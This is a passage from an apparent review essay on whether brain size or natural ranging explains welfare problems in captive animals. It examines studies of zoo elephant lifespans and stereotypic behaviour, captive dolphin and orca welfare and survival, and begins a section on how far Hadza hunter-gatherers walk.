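Brain size predicted problems in captive parrots but ranging did not, while the reverse was true in carnivores. This is some evidence that brain size and ranging are separate risk factors. If large brains caused problems only because large-brained species range widely, ranging should have predicted problems in parrots as well. But the result for ranging in parrots came from a manuscript on the importance of flight that was still in preparation, and the test of brain size in carnivores was weak.

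The best way to separate brain size from home range would be to put both in the same regression, as Kroshko and colleagues did with home range and daily travel. None of their published tests combined brain size with home range. Their tests of brain size allowed for body mass, which matters because heavy carnivores tend to have both large brains and large ranges.

A test of brain size and home range together would need many species. If the two had a correlation of 0.8 after allowing for body mass, the margin of error for each effect would be about 1.7 times as large as if they were unrelated, and it would take nearly three times as many species to get the same precision. The real correlation may well be lower. Bandeli and colleagues found that hippocampus size, at least, did not vary with home range in carnivores.

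The most useful species for such a test would have large brains and small ranges, or small brains and large ranges. Elephants and many dolphins have large brains and also travel long distances, so even clear evidence that they do badly in captivity could not show which trait was responsible.

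## Do elephants fare badly in zoos, and is lack of space the reason?

We can't learn from elephants whether brain size or ranging matters more, but we can learn something about the effects of space from how they fare in zoos. Zoos keep unusually full records of their elephants' births, deaths and moves, and one large project also measured how much room each animal had. Researchers can therefore compare elephants with each other, which avoids many of the problems of comparing species.

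### Shorter lives in European zoos

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) used the records of 786 female elephants in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. It compared the African elephants with 1,089 in Amboseli National Park in Kenya, and the Asian elephants with 2,905 working in Myanmar's logging industry.

The timber elephants are also captive, but they live very differently from zoo elephants. According to *Testosterone variation in a semi-captive population of Asian elephants in Myanmar*, they work five to eight hours a day and otherwise roam the surrounding forest, where they can breed with wild elephants. Vets check them throughout their lives. But handlers tame the calves at about four years old, and *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* (Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues, 2020) found that the risk of death rises by more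 than half at that age.

The table gives median lifespans for females, leaving out premature births and stillbirths.

| Population | Median lifespan (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 | 16.4 to unknown |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 | 51.5 to unknown |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 | 33.8 to 40.3 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 | 17.7 to 34.0 |
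| Asian, born in timber camps | 41.7 | 38.2 to 44.6 |

The zoo medians are uncertain. No upper limit could be estimated for African elephants, and the true median for Asian elephants could be as high as 34 years. The medians also exclude elephants that zoos imported from the wild. Even so, adult females of both species clearly died younger in zoos. Survival among adult African females in zoos improved between 1960 and 2005, but in 2005 they were still about 2.8 times as likely to die in a given year as those in Amboseli, counting only natural deaths there.

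African calves died no more often in zoos than in Amboseli, but Asian calves were more than twice as likely to die in their first year in zoos as in the timber camps. In zoos, a first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83% in the camps. Some deaths of young Asian elephants may have little to do with how zoos house them. Zein (2026) reports in *Baby elephant at National Zoo helps lead fight against deadly disease* that a herpesvirus is their leading cause of death.

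### Harm early in life

The most informative comparison in the 2008 study is between zoo-born and wild-born Asian elephants in the same zoos. The zoo-born elephants died younger as adults than the wild-born ones, which had typically arrived at about three and a half years old. Small adult enclosures cannot easily explain the difference, because both groups spent their adult lives in zoos. Clubb and colleagues inferred that something before birth or in early infancy had raised the risk for zoo-born elephants. They ruled out two other explanations, that more zoo-born elephants had inexperienced mothers and that zoo-born elephants were born more recently.

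A third explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that capture and a long journey may have killed the weaker wild calves, leaving zoos with an unusually hardy group. But the result counts against the idea that elephants suffer mainly because they miss a roaming life they once knew. If that were true, the wild-born animals should have done worse, assuming they remembered anything of their first few years.

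Asian elephants were also more likely to die in the four years after a transfer to another zoo. Calves separated early from their mothers tended to die sooner too, but this result just missed statistical significance (P ≈ 0.055). Clubb and colleagues named stress and obesity as the likely causes of early death. They reported no test of enclosure size, so their results cannot show that more room would have helped the elephants live longer.

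### Has survival improved?

Defenders of zoos replied that the wild is dangerous too. In Scientific American, Wiese pointed out that people or mishaps had killed 142 of the 1,089 Amboseli elephants. This is a fair objection to the figure of 56 years, but not to the figure of 35.9 years, which includes deaths caused by people and is still about twice the zoo figure. Mason, who co-wrote the study, told Science News (*Study raises worries for zoo-born elephants*) that she and her colleagues had different attitudes to zoos but agreed that a zoo with elephants should be able to show that it does not raise their risk of dying.

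A better objection is that the records are old. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* (Scherer, Bingaman Lackey and colleagues, 2022) used data going back to 1910 and found that adult survival had improved in both species, whereas the 2008 study had detected no improvement in Asian elephants.

The newest analysis covers more than 3,000 elephants in zoos around the world and compares 1960–1992 with 1992–2024. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026), which led the work and keeps elephants itself, reports that life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and up to 44% for males, and that survival in zoos now matches or exceeds that in Amboseli, in Samburu (also in Kenya) and in the Burmese timber camps. In its statement *ZIMS in Research*, Species360, which holds the records, links the gains to larger and more complex enclosures, softer floors, enrichment, better social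 groups and better veterinary care. Zoos made these changes over the same decades, so it is unclear from the trend how much any one of them helped.

Born Free, a group that campaigns against keeping elephants in zoos, disputes what the gains mean. In its reply to the study, *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis notes that life expectancy in zoos is still only 30 to 40 years, depending on species and sex, while wild elephants can reach 75 or 80. That is misleading, because it compares an average with a maximum. Lewis also makes two stronger points. In the recent period, calves were less likely to survive to the age of one in zoos than in the comparison populations, except for male African calves. And the African comparison includes deaths caused by people, in a period when many wild elephants face poaching and conflict with farmers.

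The second point helps to reconcile the two studies. In the 2008 study, leaving out deaths caused by people added 20 years to the median lifespan of Amboseli females. Zoo elephants may therefore now live as long as those in wild populations that lose animals to spears and guns, but still not as long as a protected elephant could. For Asian elephants the improvement is easier to accept, because both studies used timber elephants for comparison. But ZSL's statement gives no separate figures for elephants born in zoos, the group that did worst in the 2008 study. According to a 2021 report by the UK's Elephant Welfare Group, cited by Lewis, captive-born elephants in UK zoos still had a median lifespan of under 20 years, largely because so many died young.

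### Swaying in North American zoos

An elephant can live long and still be unhappy, so researchers have also studied behaviour and health. The largest such project covered 255 elephants at 68 North American zoos. *Determining Connections between the Daily Lives of Zoo Elephants and Their Welfare* (Meehan, Mench and colleagues, 2016) summarises its results. The team tested whether more than 50 features of the elephants' housing, company, care and history were linked to problems such as obesity, sore feet and infertility.

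*The Days and Nights of Zoo Elephants* (Greco, Meehan and colleagues, 2016), the part on stereotypic behaviour, covered 89 elephants at 39 of the zoos. Staff filmed each elephant for about 12 hours in summer and 12 in winter, and Greco watched 32 of them at night with night-vision equipment. The researchers recorded each animal's behaviour at five-minute intervals.

By day, 76 of the 89 elephants performed stereotypic behaviour, and by night 22 of the 32 did. It took up an average of 15.5% of their active time by day and 24.8% by night, more than any other behaviour except feeding. Elephants are less active at night, so this was roughly 12% of all daytime observations and 15% of all night-time ones. Asian elephants spent much more of their active time on it than African elephants did, with 21% against 9% by day and 35% against 10% by night. Greco and colleagues suggest that many of the Asian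 elephants may have spent their early years in circuses or work camps, though the species may also differ genetically.

About 91% of the daytime stereotypic behaviour consisted of movements such as swaying, not pacing. In carnivores, home range is linked mainly to route-tracing, such as pacing, so an elephant that sways on the spot may have a different problem from a polar bear that walks in circles, even though both species range widely.

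The researchers then built statistical models to see which features best predicted how much of this behaviour each elephant showed. The table gives the significant predictors.

| Predictor | Effect by day | Effect by night |
|---|---|---|
| Being Asian, not African | 4.1 times as much | 8.0 times as much |
| Each transfer between zoos | 17.5% more | 11.5% more |
| Each extra 10% of time housed alone | 9% more | Not in final model |
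| Each extra 10% of time with young elephants | 15% less | Too few data |
| Each extra 10% of time in keeper-led activities | 11.5% less | Not applicable |
| One more elephant in the average group | Not in final model | 25% less |
| Each extra 10% of time with a choice of indoors or outdoors | Not in final model | 13% less |

These effects multiply, so an elephant that had moved three times, about the average, would be expected to show 1.175³, or about 1.6, times as much stereotypic behaviour by day as a similar elephant that had never moved. One that always lived alone would be expected to show about two and a half times as much as one that never lived alone.

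The evidence about company is the most consistent. Time alone and group size each predicted the behaviour by day and by night when the researchers tested each one on its own. The evidence for choice is weaker. Access to both indoor and outdoor areas did not by itself predict the behaviour at night (P = 0.75), and an effect appeared only after the model allowed for other differences between the 32 elephants. An indoor area also offers warmth and a place to hide, so elephants may benefit from these rather than from having a choice.

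These findings don't prove that living alone or being moved between zoos causes swaying. A zoo may keep an elephant alone or send it elsewhere because it is already disturbed or gets on badly with the herd. Greco and colleagues also could not determine whether early separation from the mother matters, because they knew the age at separation for only 10 elephants.

### What the same project found about space

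Most zoo elephants use several areas during a day, so the size of the main paddock is a poor measure of how much space an elephant has. The researchers averaged the size of the areas each elephant used, weighted by the time it spent in them. If an elephant spends 8 hours in a 4,000-square-metre paddock and 16 hours in a 200-square-metre barn, its average is (8 × 4,000 + 16 × 200) ÷ 24, or about 1,470 square metres. This is much less than the size of the paddock because the elephant spends most of its time in the barn.

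Greco and colleagues tested space by itself and found that elephants with more space showed less stereotypic behaviour by day and by night. They had expected space to be among the best predictors, but it did not appear in either final model. One possible reason is that large enclosures helped mainly by holding larger groups. That would fit the daytime results, in which total space predicted the behaviour but space per elephant did not (P = 0.45).

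But the models do not show that space is unimportant. When larger enclosures tend to hold larger groups, a model may include only the variable that predicts slightly better in that sample. Greco and colleagues advise against ignoring space in future studies, partly because a herd of several generations needs room.

Space was also a poor predictor of other problems. It did not predict obesity or female infertility. Meehan and colleagues report that elephants with more space walked slightly less and had slightly more foot abnormalities. However, African elephants with more outdoor space at night spent more time lying down to rest. The type of floor mattered more. Time on concrete or stone was the strongest predictor of joint and muscle problems, and the second strongest predictor of foot problems, after age.

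All these comparisons are between zoo enclosures. Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that research on larger areas might find benefits that their study could not. Elephants may benefit greatly from having a whole valley even if doubling the size of their paddock helps them little.

### The elephants at Whipsnade Zoo

Whipsnade, ZSL's zoo north of London, has rebuilt its elephant housing and changed how it cares for the animals. Finch, Sach and colleagues observed the zoo's eight Asian elephants between August 2018 and February 2019 (*Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare*, 2020). All five researchers worked for ZSL.

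Three of the eight elephants showed no stereotypic behaviour. The other five showed significantly less than the average for Asian elephants in a 2008 survey of UK zoos by Harris and colleagues. The adult male spent 81% of the day feeding and the adult females 70%, compared with 45% in the survey. They slept on deep sand, and keepers hung hay in raised nets to make it last.

The study compared one group of elephants over about six months with a national average from a decade earlier. Despite its title, it did not follow the same elephants over the years. Some of the adults at Whipsnade may never have swayed much. All the adults had been in the 2008 survey, so comparing each animal with its own earlier record would have been far more convincing.

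In winter, the main group moved from a grass paddock of 13,000 square metres to a sand one of 1,500. Finch and colleagues do not report stereotypic behaviour separately for the two seasons, so we cannot tell whether it changed when the elephants had less space. The change from grass to sand would also have made any difference hard to attribute to space.

Even in this improved zoo, the elephants had social problems. Two of the females got on so badly that keepers had to split the eight elephants into two groups, and one of the pair moved to another zoo during the study. The adult male and a four-year-old male often stayed close together in summer but lived apart in winter, when the enclosure did not allow them to mix. More space, or at least more separate areas, might have made these relationships easier to manage.

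### How far does an elephant need to walk?

How far wild elephants walk depends on where they live, so no single distance or area is natural for them. Where food and water are plentiful and close together, an elephant can meet its needs in a small area. In dry country it may have to travel a long way between the two, and its range can be many times larger. This variation weakens the common argument that zoo elephants need vast enclosures because wild ones walk so far.

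This also makes it hard to say whether elephants are an itinerant species. Suppose two elephants each walk 10 km a day, one within a range of 50 km² and the other within 5,000 km² (these figures are invented). Their daily-to-annual travel ratios are 0.40, close to the published value for the American mink, and 0.04, close to that for the giant panda. A zoo could not tell from the species average how widely its own elephants would have roamed in the wild.

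Estimates of how far zoo elephants walk are often only approximate. *Conserved core microbiota in managed and free-ranging Loxodonta africana elephants*, a study of gut microbes, sorted all 21 African savanna elephants in French zoos into those that walked less than 5 km a day and those that walked more. This division cannot show whether zoo elephants walk less than wild ones. The North American results do suggest that a larger enclosure is not enough to make elephants walk further. A zoo elephant has little reason to cross a large paddock if its food is always in the same corner.

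*Release From Captivity Allows African Savannah Elephant Movement Patterns to Converge* describes six adult females that had once carried tourists and whose movements came to resemble those of wild elephants after their release began in 2021. They were better prepared than most zoo elephants because they had already been foraging in the wild by day and returning to pens at night. Captivity had not destroyed their ability to roam, but they had to find their own food after release, so the need to eat may explain their travels as well as any urge to move on.

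Walking is good for elephants whether or not they have a drive to do it. In *Commonalities in Management and Husbandry Factors Important for Health and Welfare*, Brown, Bansiddhi and colleagues (2020) review their own studies in North America and Thailand and report that most captive elephants in both places were overweight or obese. North American elephants were less likely to be overweight if keepers walked them for at least 14 hours a week. In Thailand, elephants that worked longer and walked further carrying riders were also in better condition. Neither result depends on a large enclosure, since a keeper can walk an elephant along the same path every day.

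### Do elephants do badly even in good zoos?

There is strong evidence that elephants have often done badly in zoos. Adults died young in the European records, most of the North American elephants showed stereotypic behaviour, and many calves still die. It is much less clear that elephants do badly even when zoos keep them well. Brown and colleagues found lower stress hormone levels in elephants with more stimulating and less restrictive surroundings, and African females in zoos with more varied enrichment were more likely to have normal ovarian cycles. Greco and colleagues found that enrichment did not predict stereotypic behaviour, but they measured what each zoo offered, not what each elephant used.

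Few zoos may have provided enough enrichment for a fair test. A review that Faunalytics summarises in *Challenges In Meeting Captive Elephants' Welfare Needs* found that puzzles and similar activities are so costly and time-consuming that zoos seldom use them enough to make up for a poor environment. The review describes social needs as perhaps the hardest to meet, because many captive herds consist of unrelated animals and transfers keep breaking up their relationships. According to figures that Lewis cites, the average group in UK zoos has 2.7 adult females, compared with 6 to 60 in the wild.

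Current evidence supports company and early life more strongly than lack of space as explanations for elephants' problems in zoos. Time alone, small groups and transfers all predict more stereotypic behaviour. Transfers also predict earlier death in Asian elephants, and zoo-born elephants died younger than imported elephants in the same zoos. But the Burmese timber elephants that outlived zoo elephants in the 2008 study have both company and a forest to roam, so either could explain their longer lives. Zoos could test the effects of company and space separately by adding compatible elephants to some herds without enlarging their enclosures, and enlarging other herds' enclosures without adding elephants.

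## Do dolphins and whales fare badly in captivity?

Like elephants, many cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) have large brains, live in complex societies and can travel a long way in a day. How well they fare in captivity seems to depend a great deal on the species. Bottlenose dolphins in well-run facilities now live at least as long as those in several wild populations and seldom show clear stereotypic behaviour. Orcas (killer whales) seem to do worse, although one influential comparison of their survival was unfair to captivity.

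Marino, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *An update on captive cetacean welfare*, estimate that more than 3,500 cetaceans are held captive in about 350 facilities. About 87% are common bottlenose dolphins. North America has about 480 of these dolphins, along with 60 belugas and 18 orcas. By late 2025, Canada, France and Belgium had passed bans or phase-outs, and Mexico's Senate had approved one. China had more than 100 dolphin facilities, having opened about 30 in five years.

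Many of the researchers have a stake in the answer. Marino works for the Whale Sanctuary Project and New York University. Her co-authors come from two animal protection groups, an elephant consultancy, the University of Washington and Colorado College. The most prominent critic of their work, Kelly Jaakkola, works at the Dolphin Research Center in Florida, which keeps dolphins. *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* (Jaakkola, Bruck and colleagues, 2020) criticised an earlier review of captive orcas by Marino's team. Jaakkola's four co-authors work at universities in Texas, Massachusetts and Bristol, and the five say they disagree about whether anyone should keep orcas.

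### Do dolphins need more room to swim?

Marino and colleagues argue that no pool comes close to a cetacean's natural surroundings. SeaWorld's orca pools average about 26 by 16 metres, and one of the largest orca pools in the world, at Nagoya in Japan, measures 60 by 30 metres. Wild orcas are known to travel up to 225 km in a day, about 1,500 laps of the Nagoya pool, though they usually travel less.

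The best evidence on pool size comes from bottlenose dolphins. *Towards understanding the welfare of cetaceans in accredited zoos and aquariums* (Lauderdale, Mellen and colleagues, 2021) summarises the Cetacean Welfare Study. The study, led from Brookfield Zoo, collected data from 43 accredited facilities in seven countries in 2018 and 2019. The researchers looked for links between the dolphins' behaviour and 21 features of their lives, including age, pools, training and enrichment.

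To study movement for the project, Lauderdale, Shorter and colleagues (2021), in *Bottlenose dolphin habitat and management factors related to activity and distance traveled*, used suction cups to attach tags to two dolphins at each site, one day a week for five weeks at a time. They analysed about 1,050 hours of daytime swimming by 60 dolphins in 31 habitats, excluding training sessions.

The tagged captive dolphins swam an average of 2.32 km an hour during the day. *Are Dolphins Kept in Impoverished Environments?* (Jaakkola, 2023) cites figures of up to 30 to 50 km a day for wild dolphins, or 1.25 to 2.09 km an hour. This comparison overstates how far captive dolphins swim, because they slow down at night, when the tags weren't recording. But even a dolphin that swam at half speed for 12 hours a night would cover about 42 km a day. Pools evidently don't stop dolphins from swimming far,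 just as small enclosures don't stop tigers from walking.

The volume, length and depth of the habitat did not predict how far dolphins swam. Dolphins trained on a predictable schedule swam about 0.56 km further per hour than those on a less predictable one. Dolphins that received new kinds of enrichment twice a year also swam further than those that received them once a year or less, but the second group had only two dolphins. Monthly or weekly novelty made no significant difference in the same model, which makes it doubtful that novelty was the cause.

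The researchers also measured acceleration, a rough guide to how much energy the dolphins used, and found that it increased with the volume of water. Lauderdale and colleagues call the effect weak because its coefficient was 0.03, against 0.30 for providing new enrichment monthly or weekly. But the two aren't directly comparable, because 0.03 is the increase for each extra 1,000 cubic metres, and the habitats ranged from 38 to 25,200 cubic metres. Doubling the median habitat of 1,700 cubic metres would add only about 0.05 to an average score of 2.31, but going from the median to the largest would add about 0.7, more than twice the effect of new enrichment. That estimate probably depends on a few very large habitats, so it is only a hint that a vast pool might make dolphins more active.

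Only five of the 21 features examined across the whole project concerned enrichment, but they accounted for 14 of the 31 significant links with behaviour. Dolphins with access to more separate pools behaved in more varied ways, which fits the idea that captive animals benefit from choice, but those in deeper pools behaved in less varied ways. However, nobody has yet validated varied behaviour as a sign of good welfare.

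The study was observational, so it can't establish that differences in care caused differences in behaviour. Dolphins offered a wider variety of enrichment did more route-tracing, but Lauderdale and colleagues suspect that keepers offered more variety to animals that were already circling. If they are right, other links could also run from the dolphins' behaviour to their care. Differences between facilities could also explain some links, since those that often buy new equipment may also have more or better staff.

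Marino and colleagues object that all the pools were too small for the study to reveal the benefits of space. The longest habitat was about 13 times as long as the shortest, but that difference is tiny compared with the difference between a pool and the sea. The average habitat was 41 metres long, and even a circle that wide would have only about 1/15,000 of the area of the smallest wild home range they cite, which is 20 square kilometres. The objection is sound, but it is a reason to be uncertain about whether dolphins need large spaces, not to conclude that they do.

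Size clearly matters in very small pools. Jaakkola describes two dolphins that swam more in an oval pool of about 16 by 12 metres than in a round one 9 metres across. Three others kept pressing their heads against the walls of small, barren pools and stopped as soon as they moved to larger ones. Both kinds of pool were much smaller than those in the 2021 study.

Sea pens, which are netted-off areas of sea, offer some evidence about the effects of larger spaces. One group of dolphins swam more and floated less in open sea pens than in closed pools. But sea pens also have fish, currents and a natural seabed, so the dolphins may have responded to these. In the 2021 study, living in an ocean habitat predicted less time near the surface, but it did not predict greater activity or more social behaviour.

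### Circling, biting and company

Bottlenose dolphins in pools spend a lot of time swimming around the edge. Whether this counts as route-tracing depends on how strictly researchers define it. Jaakkola explains that recent studies looked for a nearly unvarying path, such as one with turns in the same places. Part of the 2021 study covered 47 dolphins at 25 facilities and found almost no route-tracing, an average of 0.00 times a minute after rounding. In an older study, dolphins circled clockwise but varied their route and where they came up to breathe.

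She suggests that dolphins circle because it is the closest they can get to sustained travel in a pool. This weakens her case a little, because pacing may also be the closest a bear can get to leaving. A flexible route therefore does not show that a dolphin is content. The low figures do show that rigid repetition is rare in accredited facilities, but not how dolphins would compare with polar bears if researchers scored both the same way.

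The behaviour of captive orcas causes more concern. They often bite and grind their teeth on hard surfaces, and a large survey in the United States and Spain found that about 69% of captive orcas had fractured lower teeth. Some wild orcas also have badly worn teeth because they eat rough-skinned sharks, but Marino and colleagues report that severe injuries to the crown are rare in the wild. Captive orcas swallow dead fish that keepers throw into their mouths, so their food is unlikely to have caused these fractures.

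This damage is good evidence that something is wrong, but not that orcas miss roaming. In carnivores, home range predicted route-tracing much better than it predicted stereotypic behaviour as a whole. In hoofed mammals, repetitive use of the mouth was associated with diet and feeding. Orcas might bite because they have no prey to catch and handle, because they are bored, or because they cannot get away from one another.

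Captivity may also harm dolphins and whales by disrupting their social lives. Wild orcas live in family groups with their own dialects, and male bottlenose dolphins form lasting alliances. In captivity, managers choose the groups and sometimes separate mothers from their young after weaning. A dolphin that loses a fight in a pool may also be unable to swim away as it could in the sea.

Marino and colleagues argue that this makes aggression worse. Jaakkola replies that nobody has directly compared aggression in wild and captive dolphins, that wild dolphins sometimes kill one another, and that the 2021 study found little fighting. The evidence on orcas is more troubling. Captive orcas have killed four people, while there are no known direct attacks on people by wild orcas. But people spend far more time close to captive orcas than to wild ones, so these counts do not measure how aggressive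 the animals are.

Jaakkola's 2023 paper replies to Jacobs and colleagues, including Marino, who claimed that captivity damages cetaceans' brains. They inferred this largely from laboratory animals kept in impoverished conditions, meaning alone in a small cage with nothing to do. Accreditation rules require company and enrichment for dolphins, so Jaakkola is right that their housing doesn't fit that description. She also calls "not impoverished" a very low standard, and in *Minding the Minds* (2024) she concedes that marine mammals' mental needs have received comparatively little attention.

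The good results for dolphins also come only from accredited facilities. The 2021 study covered 43 of these, which is 12% of the 350 facilities that Marino and colleagues count worldwide, so their estimate that only about 2.3% appear to be accredited must be too low. But most facilities were not in the study, and there is almost no research on unaccredited ones.

### Disease and stress hormones

Marino and colleagues list many illnesses in captive cetaceans, including pneumonia, stomach ulcers and skin infections. At least 15 of the 22 orcas that died in American parks between 1990 and 2010 had infectious or inflammatory disease. Jaakkola and colleagues, responding to similar figures in the earlier review, point out that every animal dies of something. To show that captivity is to blame, researchers would need to know how often wild orcas die of the same diseases, but they seldom get to examine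 the bodies of wild orcas.

This objection doesn't apply to illnesses that researchers have compared directly. Low urinary citrate, which promotes kidney stones, is four times as common in captive bottlenose dolphins as in wild ones. Captive dolphins are also prone to a build-up of iron that can damage the liver. Marino and colleagues link both problems to diet, so better food might do more to prevent them than a larger pool. Other comparisons are difficult because many parks do not release medical files or post-mortem reports.

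The evidence on cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, is more favourable to captivity. Jaakkola and colleagues cite several studies in which captive bottlenose dolphins had no more cortisol than wild ones. Marino and colleagues cite a study that found more cortisol in dolphins in closed pools than in those in open sea pens. Both findings could be true, because the second compares two kinds of captivity rather than captivity with the wild.

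The sampling method could also hide a difference. Lauderdale and colleagues mention harbour porpoises that had lower cortisol when trained to cooperate with sampling than when staff took them out of the water. If researchers catch wild dolphins but sample trained captive ones, the wild animals may look more stressed than they normally are. Cortisol also rises during play and mating, so a normal level is weak evidence of good welfare. In an earlier review, Marino's team asserted that captive orcas suffer chronic stress, but they cited no hormone measurements from captive orcas, only a study of bottlenose dolphins on a day of noisy drilling.

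### How long do captive dolphins and orcas live?

Older studies usually reported the share of animals that died each year. *Towards a New Paradigm of Non-Captive Research on Cetacean Cognition* gives figures of 6.4% for captive bottlenose dolphins and 3.9% for wild ones, and describes the difference as not statistically significant. It could still be a large difference. If the risk of death is the same at every age and a share S of the animals survives each year, average lifespan L is:

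L = −1 / ln(S)

With annual survival at 0.936 in captivity and 0.961 in the wild, average lifespan is about 15 years in captivity and 25 in the wild. A study with too few deaths to detect a difference in annual survival may therefore miss a ten-year gap in lifespan.

The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in survival when survival is high. Marino and colleagues mention a disputed estimate of 47.7 years for captive orcas, which corresponds to annual survival of about 97.9%. If survival were one percentage point lower, L would be 32 years. Among 18 orcas, one extra death every five or six years would lower survival by that much.

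The risk of death is high for calves and old animals and lower for those in between. Jaakkola and colleagues complain that the earlier orca review rejected a favourable estimate for assuming a constant risk, but accepted older, unfavourable estimates that made the same assumption.

#### Old records and new ones

Combining data from different periods can make captivity look worse than it is now. Bottlenose dolphins face about six times the usual risk of death just after capture, and again after each transfer between facilities. Older records contain many wild-caught animals, while most dolphins in zoos today were born in captivity.

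*Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (Tidière, Colchero and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by dividing the records of 992 bottlenose dolphins into three periods. Life expectancy rose between the first period, before 1990, and the last, from 2005 to 2020. Among dolphins that reached the age of one, life expectancy in the last period was at least 1.65 times that of wild dolphins for females and 1.77 times for males. The research team included many people from zoos and from Species360, which supplied the records.

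The size of this advantage depends on which wild dolphins the captive ones are compared with. One of the two wild populations lives in Florida's Indian River Lagoon, where human activity has damaged the dolphins' health. The data for the other, in the Gulf of Mexico, came from dolphins stranded on shore between 1986 and 2003. The captive records leave out SeaWorld and some unaccredited zoos, which could bias the result in either direction.

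In another comparison, Jaakkola and Willis (2019) estimated life expectancy in American facilities at 28.2 years, significantly higher than in two of three wild populations. Marino and colleagues accept that captive bottlenose dolphins survive at least as well as some wild ones, but say that animals with protection and veterinary care ought to live longer. This is reasonable for dolphins, which face sharks, fishing nets and pollution in the wild. Protection from these dangers could also let a captive dolphin live a long time even if its life is dull.

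#### Why orca comparisons are harder

Orcas also survive longer in captivity than they used to. Marino and colleagues cite median survival times of 3.9 years for orcas that entered captivity before 1985 and 11.8 years for those that entered later. Most captive orcas still do not reach 30, whereas wild females in the Pacific Northwest live 46 to 50 years on average and males about 30.

These figures start at different ages. Jaakkola and colleagues found that the main studies of wild orcas counted calves only from six months old, while a 2015 study of captive orcas by Jett and Ventre counted them from birth and included stillbirths. An estimated 37% to 50% of wild calves die before six months, compared with 26% in captivity.

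Suppose that 80% of six-month-old calves reach the age of 15 both in captivity and in the wild. (The 80% is invented.)

| Starting point | Captive calves reaching 15 | Wild calves reaching 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months for both | 80% | 80% |
| Birth for captive calves, six months for wild ones | 59% | 80% |
| Birth for both, with 42% of wild calves dying early | 59% | 46% |

The mismatched comparison in the middle row makes captivity look much worse, although older calves survive equally well in both places. In the bottom row, captivity looks better. Captive orcas may still live shorter lives than wild ones, but the mismatched comparison can't show that.

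Life expectancy also varies among wild orca populations. The earlier review gave an average of 46 years for females and 31 for males, but the studies it cited contain estimates from 30 to 50 years for females and 19 to 31 for males, depending on the population and period. These studies covered fish-eating orcas. Comparable estimates for the growing population of mammal-eating orcas on the same coast appeared only in August 2026, in *Life History and Reproductive Parameters in an Increasingly Abundant Killer Whale Population* (Kotik, Doniol-Valcroze and colleagues, 2026), which found that several aspects of their life history matched those of the fish-eaters.

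Captive orcas have probably had shorter lives than wild ones, but there is no reliable figure for the current gap. Belugas also appear to survive poorly in captivity, though Marino and colleagues say the figures need updating.

### What dolphins with small home ranges suggest

Bottlenose dolphins are an unusual test of the ranging hypothesis because some swim far every day within a small area. Marino and colleagues report home ranges from 20 to 344 square kilometres, while other bottlenose dolphins make journeys of up to 4,200 km. Most captive bottlenose dolphins are the coastal type, like those in Sarasota Bay, Florida.

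Sarasota dolphins average about 1.2 km an hour during the day, or roughly 30 km over 24 hours if they kept that pace. The table uses this distance to estimate the daily-to-annual travel ratio that predicted pacing in carnivores. The figures for belugas and orcas are even rougher.

| | Home range (km²) | Perimeter as a circle (km) | Daily travel (km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal bottlenose dolphin, smallest range | 20 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |
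| Coastal bottlenose dolphin, largest range | 344 | 66 | 30 | 0.46 |
| Beluga, summer core range only | 36,349 | 676 | 50 | 0.07 |
| Fish-eating orca, Salish Sea | 18,000 | 476 | At most 225 | At most 0.47 |

Coastal bottlenose dolphins look sedentary by this measure, with ratios on either side of the red fox's 1.17. Belugas have about the same ratio as wolves. The orcas in the table belong to a population that biologists call "resident", but their range is at least 50 times as large as the dolphins'. Their ratio is 0.47 only if they swim the maximum distance every day. At a more ordinary 75 km a day, it would be 0.16.

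If an itinerant life makes captivity harder, bottlenose dolphins should cope better than belugas and orcas, and they seem to. The dolphins are also evidence against the simpler idea that animals suffer because they cannot travel their natural daily distance. A large brain alone cannot explain the pattern either, because bottlenose dolphins also have large brains.

Three species are very weak evidence, though, and they differ in more than ranging. A six-metre orca in an average SeaWorld pool has about four body lengths of water in front of it, while a three-metre dolphin in the average dolphin habitat has nearly 14. Orcas might therefore do badly because their pools are too small for their bodies, whatever their natural range. Researchers have also studied training and enrichment far more in dolphins.

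Jaakkola and colleagues reject any extrapolation from land carnivores to orcas. They argue that the two groups are only distantly related, live very differently and receive different care, since trainers give orcas regular exercise. The first two reasons are good, especially as ranging did not predict stereotypic behaviour in hoofed mammals or parrots. The exercise argument is less persuasive, because lack of travel does not seem to make carnivores pace. Both sides repeat the 2003 finding that wide-ranging carnivores lose more infants, which Kroshko and colleagues had failed to confirm in 2016.

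Neither side bases its case on a phylogenetic comparison of cetacean species. Marino and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which Mason judged that bottlenose dolphins and finless porpoises cope better than orcas, Fraser's dolphins and Dall's porpoises. Body size can't explain all of these differences, since Dall's porpoises are smaller than most bottlenose dolphins. A formal comparison would need 20 or so species for reasonable statistical power, which would be hard to achieve because parks keep few species in sizeable numbers.

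Comparing dolphins within one species would be more practical. Researchers could compare captive bottlenose dolphins descended from populations with small coastal ranges with those descended from wide-ranging populations, keeping both groups in similar pools with similar training. If natural ranging affects welfare in captivity, the dolphins from wide-ranging populations should swim in circles more and lose more calves. Most captive bottlenose dolphins are coastal, so we can infer little from their long lives about how an offshore dolphin would fare.

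## Are human beings a wide-ranging species that suffers when confined?

Hunter-gatherers range much more widely than other apes. They walk roughly 10 km a day, use a large area over the year and, in most societies, move camp several times a year. Yet most people today live in one place and seem to manage. Studies of confined people can't easily show whether a small space is itself harmful, because the people studied nearly always also faced isolation, monotony or a loss of choice.

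### How far do hunter-gatherers travel?

The most detailed measurements come from the Hadza, who live near Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. Wood, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered movement ecology and landscape use in Hadza hunter-gatherers*, gave GPS devices to 179 people aged 2 to 84 and recorded 2,078 person-days of movement. They worked in camps where wild food supplied an estimated 90–100% of calories, and left out days when people got a lift. Women walked an average of 7.6 km a day and men 12.9 km.

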